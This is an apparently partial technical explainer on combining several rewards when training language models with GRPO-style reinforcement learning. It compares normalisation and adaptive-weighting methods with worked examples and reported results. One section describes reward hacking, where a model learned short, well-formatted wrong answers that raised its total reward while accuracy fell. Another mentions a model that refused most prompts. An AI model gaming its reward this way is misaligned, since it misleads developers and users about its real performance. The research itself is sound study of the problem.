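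Separate normalisation can also create ties. In a group of two, any reward on which the responses differ becomes +0.71 for the higher and −0.71 for the lower, however large the gap. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for readability, and the other scores 0.1 and 0.5. Plain-sum GRPO scores the first higher, with totals of 1.3 and 0.6. Separate normalisation gives both a total of zero, because a lead of 0.8 on accuracy counts as much as a lead of 0.1 on readability.

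### A weighted sum whose weights change with the prompt

Within any one group, normalising each reward separately still produces a weighted sum, with weights $w_i/\sigma_i$ instead of $w_i$, so two rollouts tie whenever their sums under these weights are equal. The combinations of rewards that tie are different from those under the original weights, and they change again on the next prompt because the standard deviations are different.

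For a reward of 0 or 1 that k of G rollouts earn, the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)/(G(G-1))}$. In a group of 16, that is 0.52 when eight rollouts earn the reward and 0.25 when 15 do. Dividing equal stated weights of 1 by these standard deviations gives effective weights of 1.94 and 4. So on a prompt where half the answers are correct and only one has bad formatting, format counts about twice as much as correctness, and a wrong answer with good formatting outranks a correct one with bad formatting. On a prompt where 15 answers are correct and half have good formatting, the order reverses, even though the developer's preferences are the same.

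With very large groups, these shifting weights correspond to an explicit objective. If the model earns a 0-or-1 reward with probability p on a prompt, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the gradient of p by this standard deviation gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. If we ignore clipping, separate normalisation therefore raises a weighted sum of these transformed probabilities, while Dr. GRPO raises a weighted sum of the probabilities themselves. The transformation is steepest near 0 and 1, so with equal weights, raising format from 98% to 99% adds about four times as much to the transformed sum as raising correctness from 50% to 51%.

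*Two is better than one* (2026) argues the opposite, that normalising each reward separately removes an unintended reweighting and lets the stated weights control the mix. This view is closer to the truth if the rewards are uncorrelated and a weight is meant to set how much a reward influences the ranking of responses, rather than how much one point of that reward is worth.

### One format failure among sixteen

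The changing weights have their largest effect when nearly all rollouts in a group get the same value for one reward. Suppose a group has 16 rollouts. Eight are correct, and one of those eight is the only rollout with bad formatting.

| Rollouts | Number | Total | Plain-sum GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 7 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |
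| Wrong, well formatted | 8 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 |

Correctness contributes 0.97 to each correct rollout and −0.97 to each wrong one. Format contributes 0.25 to each of the 15 rollouts that passed and −3.75 to the one that failed. The correct answer with bad formatting therefore gets an advantage of 0.97 − 3.75 = −2.78, and a wrong answer with good formatting gets −0.97 + 0.25 = −0.72. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the update pushes almost four times as hard against the correct answer, including its sound reasoning. The other seven correct rollouts outweigh this, so the average advantage of the eight correct ones is still 0.72.

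A single failure among G rollouts gets a normalised score of $-(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$ on that reward. This is −1.5 in a group of four, −3.75 in a group of 16 and −7.88 in a group of 64, although each rollout makes up a smaller share of a larger group. A single success gets the same score with a positive sign, which should help a model learn a behaviour it has only just started to show.

A developer may well want a penalty this strong if the single failure is a harmful response, but the penalty is out of proportion if the failure is a formatting slip or a mistake by the program that checks the format.

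Nearly unanimous groups cause the same problem with a single reward, which is why Dr. GRPO drops the division. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training models as agents, proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimated update for one prompt. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt.

Continuous rewards raise the same concern, since they are almost never equal. Olaleye and colleagues describe groups of four responses that all passed a format check and had length rewards between 0.61 and 0.76. The format reward is constant in these groups and contributes nothing, while separate normalisation scales the small differences in length up to full size. They suggest this as one reason their method scored higher than GDPO, but they did not test it against the other explanations they give. NVIDIA's code adds 0.0001 to each divisor,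 but this offers little protection, since a reward with a standard deviation of only 0.001 would still reach 91% of full size.

### Tool calling

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call external tools. They used groups of four rollouts and 100 training steps, and took the other settings from an existing recipe designed for GRPO. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference answer. The team trained each model five times with each method and tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use.

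| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, plain-sum GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, plain-sum GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures with both models, though its lead in format with the larger model was only 0.6 percentage points. That gap is hard to interpret because the averages come without a measure of how much the five runs differed.

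The 0% format score is surprising because, by Liu and colleagues' count, removing the division by the standard deviation slightly increases the number of distinct advantages. If more distinct advantages meant better training, the score should have risen. They conclude that removing the division can make training unstable.

The model probably learnt correctness but not format because the correctness reward has a larger scale, which matters when the totals aren't divided by their standard deviation. On a prompt where all four responses are equally correct and two have the right format, the totals differ from their mean by 0.5. On a prompt where two responses score −3 for correctness and two score 3, with the same format throughout, they differ by 3. Dividing by the standard deviation gives ±0.87 on both prompts. Without the division, the first prompt, which could teach the model about format,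 has only a sixth of the second's influence.

GDPO may have beaten plain-sum GRPO both because adding first gives different outcomes the same score and because the rewards have unequal spreads, the problem Ichihara and colleagues studied. The experiment combines these two effects, since correctness has a range six times as wide as format's. A run of plain-sum GRPO with correctness rescaled to between 0 and 1 would have helped separate them.

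The experiment shows little about the effect on rare failures. In a group of four, a 0-or-1 reward that varies has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58, so the effective weight of format hardly changes across the prompts where format scores differ within the group.

### Mathematics with a length limit

In the mathematics experiment, both rewards were 0 or 1, so they had the same scale. One rewarded a correct final answer, and the other rewarded a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with groups of 16. They then sampled 16 answers to each test question and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer, so a model could exceed the 4,000-token limit and still answer correctly.

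The hardest benchmark was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table lists accuracy first, then the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | Plain-sum GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

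Neither method improved the accuracy of any of the three models on AIME, but GDPO shortened the responses with less loss of accuracy. The 1.5B model lost 0.4 points with GDPO and 6.7 with plain-sum GRPO. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 6.3-point difference amounts to about two problems. The paper reports averages over repeated runs for tool calling but not for these results.

Across the five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than plain-sum GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. It produced fewer responses over the length limit in all 15.

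That pattern fits the effect on rare failures. Both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. After that, responses over the limit were rare within each group. If one of eight correct responses in a group of 16 is too long, the arithmetic is the same as for the formatting failure, and that response's advantage is −2.78 under separate normalisation and −0.85 under plain-sum GRPO. A more negative advantage for the last few overlong responses would explain the lower violation rates. It would also explain why the longest response in each batch kept getting shorter under GDPO but grew sharply after about 400 steps under plain-sum GRPO.

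The accuracy results are harder to explain this way. GDPO pushes harder against long correct answers, which should hurt accuracy most on difficult problems, yet its clearest accuracy lead was on the difficult AIME problems. In the 1.5B model's training curves, correctness recovered further under GDPO and kept improving, while under plain-sum GRPO it began to decline after about 400 steps. Part of GDPO's lead may therefore come from more stable training, and the batch step could also have contributed to that stability.

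### Code and image captions

For code, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. The first reward was the share of test cases the program passed. The second was a gated length reward, which a response earned only if it was within the length limit and passed every test. In a second configuration, they added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The figures below are unweighted averages over the paper's four benchmarks.

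| Rewards and method | Test cases passed | Over the length limit | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Two rewards, plain-sum GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two rewards, GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three rewards, plain-sum GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three rewards, GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

GDPO's lead over plain-sum GRPO on test cases fell from 2.5 points with two rewards to almost nothing with three, and its own pass rate fell slightly. If lost distinctions were the main problem, the lead should have grown, because plain-sum GRPO gives the same score to more combinations of rewards as rewards are added. With three rewards, GDPO did better on length, by 3.4 points, and on errors, by 1.4. This looks more like GDPO spreading its influence evenly over the rewards, so that each new reward leaves less for the others. A developer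 who wants short, error-free code would choose GDPO here, but would have little reason to prefer it if only passing tests mattered.

Ye and colleagues report a much larger effect for image captions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model using groups of eight and equal weights on their three rewards. On DCScore, a benchmark of how correct and complete captions are, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after plain-sum GRPO and 52.0 with separate normalisation. They attribute the difference to plain-sum GRPO losing fine distinctions.

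But their comparison also removes the batch step and changes how much influence each reward has, so it cannot show that ties were the cause. The length of the captions suggests an imbalance between the rewards. Plain-sum GRPO made captions 27% shorter than the untrained model's, while separate normalisation made them 55% longer. When Ye and colleagues kept separate normalisation but removed the length control, captions also became shorter, by 38%, and they suspect the model was avoiding mistakes by writing less. Captions would shorten in much the same way under plain-sum GRPO if precision had come to dominate the total.

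## Why do reward weights not produce the priorities they state?

If training makes a model's answers shorter but less accurate, the obvious fix is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B with the mathematics problems and 4,000-token limit from their main experiment. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

Before training, 85.6% of the model's AIME answers were over the length limit. After plain-sum GRPO, the share was 2.1% with a length weight of 1, 2.5% with 0.75 and 2.3% with 0.5. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it, and then to just 4.9%. GDPO showed a similar pattern, with shares of 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9% at the same weights. As the weight fell, accuracy under plain-sum GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, a gain of about one problem in 30, but stayed below the 55.4% the model scored before training.

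### Why the easier reward wins at most weights

Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty between rewards. When one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model raises it first, and only a large difference in weights can compensate.

Part of the reason is that the advantage formula can cancel a reward's weight. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are wrong and some are too long. Correctness is the same for every answer, so the totals differ only by the length weight times the length reward. The standard deviation of the totals contains the same weight, so dividing by it cancels the weight. Plain-sum GRPO therefore gives these answers the same advantages with a length weight of 0.25 as with a weight of 1. Such groups are common when the main task is hard. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. GDPO applies the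 weights after normalising, so the weight does not cancel, but length is still the only reward that distinguishes the answers in these groups.

A lower weight may also only delay the result. With equal weights, the length reward nearly reached its maximum after about 100 of the 500 training steps, which leaves plenty of time for it to reach the same level under a lower weight.

The weighted sum also favoured short answers at every weight in the study. On AIME, training with equal weights cut the share of overlong answers by 83.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.2. If correctness has a weight of 1 and length a weight of w, the sum gains 0.835w and loses 0.052, so it rises unless w is below about 0.06. (This compares only two models, and on test problems rather than training problems.) A length weight of 0.25 means that a four-point drop in overlong answers makes up for a one-point drop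 in accuracy, though a developer might read it as "correctness matters four times as much". In this comparison, overlong answers fell by about 16 points for each point of accuracy lost, so the sum would still rise at that weight.

The reward that looks simpler is not always easier to learn. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the same format and correctness rewards as Liu and colleagues to train models to call tools. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had almost stopped improving. This is probably partly because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide.

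### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Instead of changing the weight, a developer can change when the model receives the easy reward. A gated reward pays out only when another reward has reached a threshold t:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \times \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The last factor is 1 when $r_l$ has reached the threshold and 0 when it has not.

Liu and colleagues gated length on correctness, so that only correct answers could earn the length reward. With a length weight of w, a short correct answer gets 1 + w, a long correct answer gets 1, and a wrong answer of any length gets 0. A correct answer therefore outranks a wrong one at any positive weight. The total is no longer a weighted sum of the original rewards, because it contains their product.

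The table gives accuracy on AIME, then the share of answers over the limit.

| Length weight | Plain-sum GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3%, 29.2% over | 57.7%, 12.3% over |
| 0.75 | 55.5%, 38.3% over | 56.0%, 31.9% over |
| 0.5 | 56.5%, 43.8% over | 57.7%, 32.1% over |
| 0.25 | 56.8%, 51.2% over | 57.7%, 32.8% over |

With a length weight of 1, gating raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. For plain-sum GRPO, gating raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Averaged over all five benchmarks, plain-sum GRPO's accuracy at this weight was 68.3% with or without the gate.

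Liu and colleagues conclude that weights behave more predictably once the reward is gated. This is clearly true for plain-sum GRPO, where each reduction in the weight gave longer answers and slightly higher accuracy. For GDPO, almost all of the change in length came when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, and lowering it further made little difference.

GDPO's better control of length may come from how it treats rare successes. Only correct answers can earn the gated length reward, so when fewer than half the answers to a prompt are correct, this reward usually has a smaller standard deviation than the correctness reward. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which gives length a larger effective weight. If two answers in a group of 16 are correct and one of those is short, length counts 1.37 times as much as correctness.

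### What the gate costs

Until the model meets the first requirement, it learns nothing about the second. In the earlier example of a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, 44% of groups contain no correct answer, so the gated length reward is zero for every rollout and has no effect. Another 37% contain exactly one correct answer, so there is no other correct answer to compare it with for length. Short and long correct answers can be compared only in the remaining 19%. Liu and colleagues did not test a gate whose condition is rarely met. Before training, their model already averaged 68% accuracy on the five benchmarks and could write short answers.

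The gate also removes any reward for keeping wrong answers short. A wrong answer of 8,000 tokens scores the same as one of 500, which helps to explain why so many AIME answers were over the limit again. This may be acceptable for length, but gating harmlessness on correctness would be a serious mistake, because the harmlessness reward would not discourage harmful content in wrong answers. A developer who wants harmless answers in every case should gate in the other direction and reward correctness only when the answer is safe.

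When a reward depends on a continuous score reaching a threshold, a small difference in that score can decide whether the whole reward is given. In Liu and colleagues' coding experiment, a program had to pass every test to earn the length reward, so one that passed nine tests out of ten got none of it. If one test is faulty, a correct program can lose the whole length reward, but it loses only that test's share of the reward for passing tests.

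### Weights that follow the spread

Another approach is to let the weights change during training. In *DVAO*, Jiang and colleagues normalise each reward separately and then multiply it by its own standard deviation in the group:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \tilde w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

They present this as giving more weight to rewards that vary more, because those carry a stronger signal. Compared with separate normalisation, it does. But the $\sigma_i$ in the weight cancels the $\sigma_i$ in the denominator, which leaves

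$$A_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_i))}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

DVAO changes only the divisor used in plain-sum GRPO, replacing the standard deviation of the total with the weighted sum of the individual rewards' standard deviations. The numerator is the same, so DVAO ranks rollouts within a group exactly as plain-sum GRPO does, and rollouts with equal totals still tie.

That change matters most when rewards conflict. In the example from Ye and colleagues, plain-sum GRPO turned a gap of 0.05 between totals into advantages of 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58, while DVAO gives 0.05, −0.03 and −0.03. Jiang and colleagues prove that DVAO's advantages are never larger than those of plain-sum GRPO, and equal them only when all the rewards are perfectly correlated.

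In the mathematics experiment, with accuracy and length weighted equally, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.2% accuracy over five benchmarks with DVAO and 39.0% with plain-sum GRPO. It kept 99.9% of answers within the length limit with DVAO and 96.4% with plain-sum GRPO. On tool calling, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% accuracy with DVAO and 51.0% with plain-sum GRPO. Since the two methods rank rollouts identically, these gains must come from how heavily each prompt is weighted and from the size of the updates, or from chance.

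In the same experiment, GDPO's accuracy in mathematics was 13.4%, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Separate normalisation without GDPO's batch step scored 38.8%, so normalising the rewards separately cannot have caused the drop. Liu and colleagues saw no such collapse in their own mathematics experiments, which makes it hard to treat the 13.4% figure as a fair measure of GDPO.

### When variance is signal and when it is noise

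DVAO and MO-GRPO, which gives every reward the same spread, make opposite assumptions. Equalising the spreads makes sense when the rewards have arbitrary units, or when the reward that varies most is noisy or easy to exploit, as readability was in the translation experiments. DVAO needs scorers that measure real differences and rewards on a common scale, where the developer has decided how many points of one reward a point of another is worth. Under those conditions, a wide spread shows that the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly on a criterion, so training has better responses to reinforce.

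Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the second condition fails in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for a fixed share of responses, chosen effectively at random. With 10% of responses corrupted, no method lost more than 0.4 points of correctness. With 30% corrupted, DVAO lost 10.2 points, nearly everything it had gained from training, while GDPO lost 5.9.

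The formula explains why DVAO is so sensitive. Once nearly every response has a length reward close to 1, that reward varies little and has little influence. Setting 30% of the length scores to zero raises their standard deviation to about 0.46, the same as for a correctness reward earned by 30% of responses. DVAO then gives the noise as much influence as the correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact losses.

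### Weights that follow what is left to learn

Several methods try to shift weight towards rewards that the model has not yet mastered. Wang and colleagues count dynamic reward weighting, by Lu and colleagues (2026), among the closest relatives of their own work, and describe it as adapting the importance of each reward over training. He and colleagues use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which they calculate over the whole batch:

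$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_i}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}$$

They call the method SAW, for stage-aware dynamic weighting. A developer can apply these weights to the raw rewards before plain-sum GRPO, or to the separately normalised rewards in GDPO. SAW gives a 0-or-1 reward more weight the less often the model earns it. If a share p of responses earn the reward, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 3 when 10% earn it, 1 when half do and about 0.1 when 99% do.

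The coefficient depends on where a reward's zero is, though not on its units. A reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a coefficient of 0.5. Adding 1 to every score cuts the coefficient to 0.17, even though the responses are the same. For rewards that can be negative, He and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score first, so the choice of that minimum affects the weighting.

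On tool calling, SAW made the model learn the format sooner but changed correctness little. Benchmark accuracy rose slightly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 32.6% to 33.5% with plain-sum GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it rose by 0.1 points with plain-sum GRPO and 1.0 points with GDPO.

Wang and colleagues instead measure how close each reward is to its maximum. They define saturation $s_i$ as the batch's mean reward on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and multiply each separately normalised reward by

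$$\tilde w_i = w_i\,(1-s_i)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0, this is GDPO. With γ = 1, a length reward at 98% of its maximum has 1/25 the weight of a correctness reward at 50% of its maximum. With γ = 0.25, the length reward has a little under half the weight of the correctness reward.

This can turn an advantage from positive to negative. Suppose a rollout's normalised scores are 1.5 for format and −1 for correctness, and the average rewards are 0.9 for format and 0.5 for correctness. GDPO gives the rollout an advantage of 0.5 before the batch step, which reinforces a wrong answer because it is well formatted. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which the sign changes, which is about 0.25 here. With any larger γ, the update makes the answer less likely.

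They also ran the main methods in one codebase, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to give correct, short responses. A response earned the full length reward if it had up to 1,024 tokens, and no length reward from 2,048 tokens. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks, and the ± figures are standard deviations over two or three training runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Mean length in tokens |
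|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0% | 22.2% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2% | 11.1% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7% | 25.6% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 ± 2.1% | 28.3% | 856 |

Shifting weight towards the unfinished reward clearly improved accuracy but made answers longer. The 2.5-point gap between the last two methods is too close to the variation between runs to show which is better. DVAO did not beat GDPO here, which weakens the case for DVAO. Saturation-aware weighting was the only method with a higher average than the untrained model, but its gains came on easier benchmarks, and its accuracy on AIME, the hardest, fell by more than 20 points.

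A reward's distance from its maximum is also an imperfect measure of how much a model can still improve. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, only an answer of zero tokens could have earned the full length reward. A correctness reward may also stay far below 1 because some reference answers are wrong. The rule keeps a high weight on such a reward even when no real improvement is possible.

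### When the total rises and accuracy falls

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with fixed, equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

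They call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. Reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a reward, but here each reward measured something the developers wanted. Yuan and colleagues argue that the model then gets stuck, because once most answers in a group are short and wrong, the update has few correct ones to reinforce. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same failure in a model trained for correctness and brevity, and attributes it to combining the rewards without giving any of them priority.

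The remedy Yuan and colleagues propose is AMRP (Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection), which calculates a priority score for each reward from running averages:

$$U_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\Big(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\,\mathrm{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{M\,U_i}{\sum_l U_l}$$

Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative numbers and rises steadily for positive ones. The first factor is large when a reward's mean $\mu_i$ is below the average $\bar\mu$ of all the means. The second is large when the reward still varies a lot given its mean, and the third is large when its recent progress $\Delta_i$ is small or negative. The constants $k_s$, λ and $k_p$ set how strongly each factor counts. Removing any one factor lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to about 57%.

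The table shows averages over three mathematics benchmarks. DRBO-delta, a version of an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, raises the weight of rewards that have recently improved most.

| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
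| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

DRBO-delta beat fixed weights on all three criteria, so training with fixed weights missed an achievable outcome that was better by the developers' own measure. A badly chosen goal alone would not explain this, which supports the claim that the model got stuck. The normalisation also matters, since accuracy was 52.5% with GDPO and the same fixed weights.

AMRP scored 23 points higher than fixed weights on accuracy but about 24 lower on format and 25 lower on length, so its equally weighted mean was lower. Yuan and colleagues point out that harder problems need longer reasoning, and that a model which runs out of tokens before closing its tags loses both the format and length rewards. On a question-answering task with citations, AMRP improved every measure for a Llama model, raising correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4.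 AMRP made almost no difference when the rewards were closely correlated scores from one reward model.

### Whose goal is it?

A developer using fixed weights can at least write down what training is supposed to maximise, but with adaptive weights that depends on more than the stated numbers. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, 99% are well formatted, and the developer weights the two rewards equally. If groups are large and these rates are the same on every prompt, the formulas give the following effective weights for one point of format, relative to 1 for a point of correctness.

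| Method | Effective weight of format |
|---|---|
| Plain sum or DVAO | 1 |
| Separate normalisation | 5.0 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.5 | 0.71 |
| SAW on normalised rewards | 0.51 |
| SAW on raw rewards | 0.10 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 1 | 0.10 |
| AMRP, with no recent progress on either | 0.10 |

For the same stated priorities, the actual priorities can differ by a factor of about 50 between methods. If the second reward were harmlessness instead of format, several of these methods would stop training against harmful responses when only the last 1% of them remained, while separate normalisation would train against them more strongly.

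Some adaptive rules still have a fixed goal, but it differs from the one set by the weights. When SAW works on normalised rewards and the spread within each group matches the spread over the batch, the standard deviations cancel, and each reward's difference from the group mean is divided by its average $\mu_i$. Dividing the gradient of $\mu_i$ by $\mu_i$ gives the gradient of $\ln \mu_i$. Apart from clipping and the size of the steps, training then maximises the sum of the logarithms, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the average rewards. A developer might prefer this, because a high score on one reward cannot make up for a score near zero on another. But the product comes from He and colleagues' formula, and most developers who use the formula will not know that they have chosen to maximise a product.

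AMRP is harder to describe this way because its weights also depend on how fast each reward has been improving. Two models with the same average rewards and spread can get different weights if one reached those values faster.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a developer can still state a preference, by giving accuracy twice the weight of format and of length. With fixed weights, this raised accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%. With AMRP, which multiplies the priority score by the preference throughout training, accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 60.7% under equal preferences. The doubled preference had almost no effect under AMRP because the adaptive rule already set the balance between the rewards.

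SAW also lets developers multiply its adaptive weights by their own priorities, but the adaptive weights can outweigh those priorities. Suppose 90% of responses earn a correctness reward and 10% earn a style reward, so the coefficients of variation are 0.33 and 3. If SAW works on raw rewards and a developer makes correctness twice as important as style, a point of style still counts 4.5 times as much as a point of correctness.

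To judge such methods, a developer needs a criterion that does not change during training. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics results, AMRP is better than fixed weights if a point of accuracy is worth more than 2.1 times a point of format or length, and better than DRBO-delta only if it is worth more than 5.4 times as much. Many developers of mathematics models would accept both rates, but equal weights treat a point of accuracy as worth the same as a point of format or length.

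## What happens when a response is better on one reward and worse on another?

Separate normalisation still adds a rollout's normalised scores together, which can hide a reward conflict. A rollout has a reward conflict when it is above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. Suppose one rollout has reward-wise advantages of 1.5 and −1.4, and another has 0.05 and 0.05. With equal weights, both get an advantage of 0.1, so they count equally in the update, even though the first is much better than its peers on one reward and much worse on the other, while the second is close to average on both.

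*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cancellation wastes training signal and proposes leaving such rollouts out of the update. The Alibaba team builds on NVIDIA's GDPO.

Cancellation in one rollout does not remove a reward from the update, though. Write $y_j$ for rollout j and $\nabla \log \pi(y_j)$ for the direction in parameter space that raises its probability fastest. If we ignore clipping and the averaging over tokens,

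$$\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i A_{i,j}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_j)=\sum_i w_i\, g_i,\qquad g_i=\sum_j A_{i,j}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_j)$$

The left side adds up the rewards within each rollout first, the right side adds up the rollouts for each reward first, and both give the same result. In the four-rollout example from the first section, two rollouts get zero, but the model still learns about correctness and format from the other two.

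### Conflicts in responses, gradients and tasks

A conflict within a rollout reflects only how that sample compares with a few others. If half of a group is correct but untagged and the other half is wrong but tagged, every rollout has a conflict, but the model can still learn to write correct answers with tags.

A gradient conflict concerns the model's parameters. The gradient of a reward, $g_i$ above, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90°, so a small step along one lowers the other reward. Some other direction still raises both rewards unless the conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

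A trade-off is real when the model is Pareto optimal, meaning that no achievable model does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Gradients cannot prove this because they only describe small steps, and a better model may exist further away. A model is Pareto stationary if no small step improves every reward, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that such a model can still fall short of Pareto optimality.

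Their experiments on Mistral-7B show that two rewards can conflict strongly and still both improve. The model started at 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone raised helpfulness to 9.52 but lowered harmlessness to −11.77. Training on harmlessness alone raised harmlessness to 13.05 but lowered helpfulness to −7.21, because the model refused most prompts. Training on both with their method raised helpfulness to 7.48 and harmlessness to 7.92, so the starting model was far from the point where one score had to fall for the other to rise.

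### How GD²PO filters rollouts

GD²PO normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then selects which rollouts to keep. The stricter of its two rules, a sign filter, discards a rollout if any two of its reward-wise advantages have opposite signs, treating zero as neutral. This removes the rollout with advantages of 1.5 and −1.4, but it would also remove one with 1.5 and −0.01.

The milder rule measures how much of the rollout's signal survives the addition:

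$$\mathrm{SNR}_j=\frac{\big|\sum_i w_iA_{i,j}\big|}{\sum_i|w_iA_{i,j}|+\epsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The rollout with 1.5 and −1.4 gets 0.1/2.9, or 0.03, while the one with 0.05 and 0.05 gets 1. GD²PO keeps a rollout only if its ratio exceeds a threshold. For two equally weighted rewards, a threshold of 0.5 lets the weaker score cancel up to a third of the stronger one, and a threshold of 0.8 allows only a ninth. Although SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, the formula doesn't measure noise. A rollout gets a low ratio if its rewards disagree, even if they are accurate.

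The last step reduces the influence of prompts that lost many rollouts. If GD²PO keeps κ of the G rollouts, it multiplies the prompt's update by κ/G. The argument is that an estimate from more rollouts is more reliable, which holds if the retained rollouts are independent and equally informative. However, the objective already divides by G rather than by κ, so losing rollouts reduces the prompt's update twice. With four rollouts and the same average contribution from each one retained, a prompt has a quarter of its full influence if two remain and a sixteenth if one remains.

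In the four-rollout example, the sign filter discards the two rollouts whose advantage was already zero. The only effect of GD²PO within that prompt is to halve its update.

Other groups change much more. In the earlier group of 16, eight answers are correct, and one of those eight has the only formatting failure. The sign filter discards that answer and all eight wrong answers, because the wrong answers' format is slightly better than average. Only the seven correct, well-formatted answers remain. All nine discarded answers have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep them, while 0.8 would discard them.

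The idea for the filter came from DAPO, an earlier method that skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Skipping those prompts loses no training signal. But the eight wrong answers here each had an advantage of −0.72, so when GD²PO filters them out, the model is no longer trained to avoid them.

### How often rewards conflict

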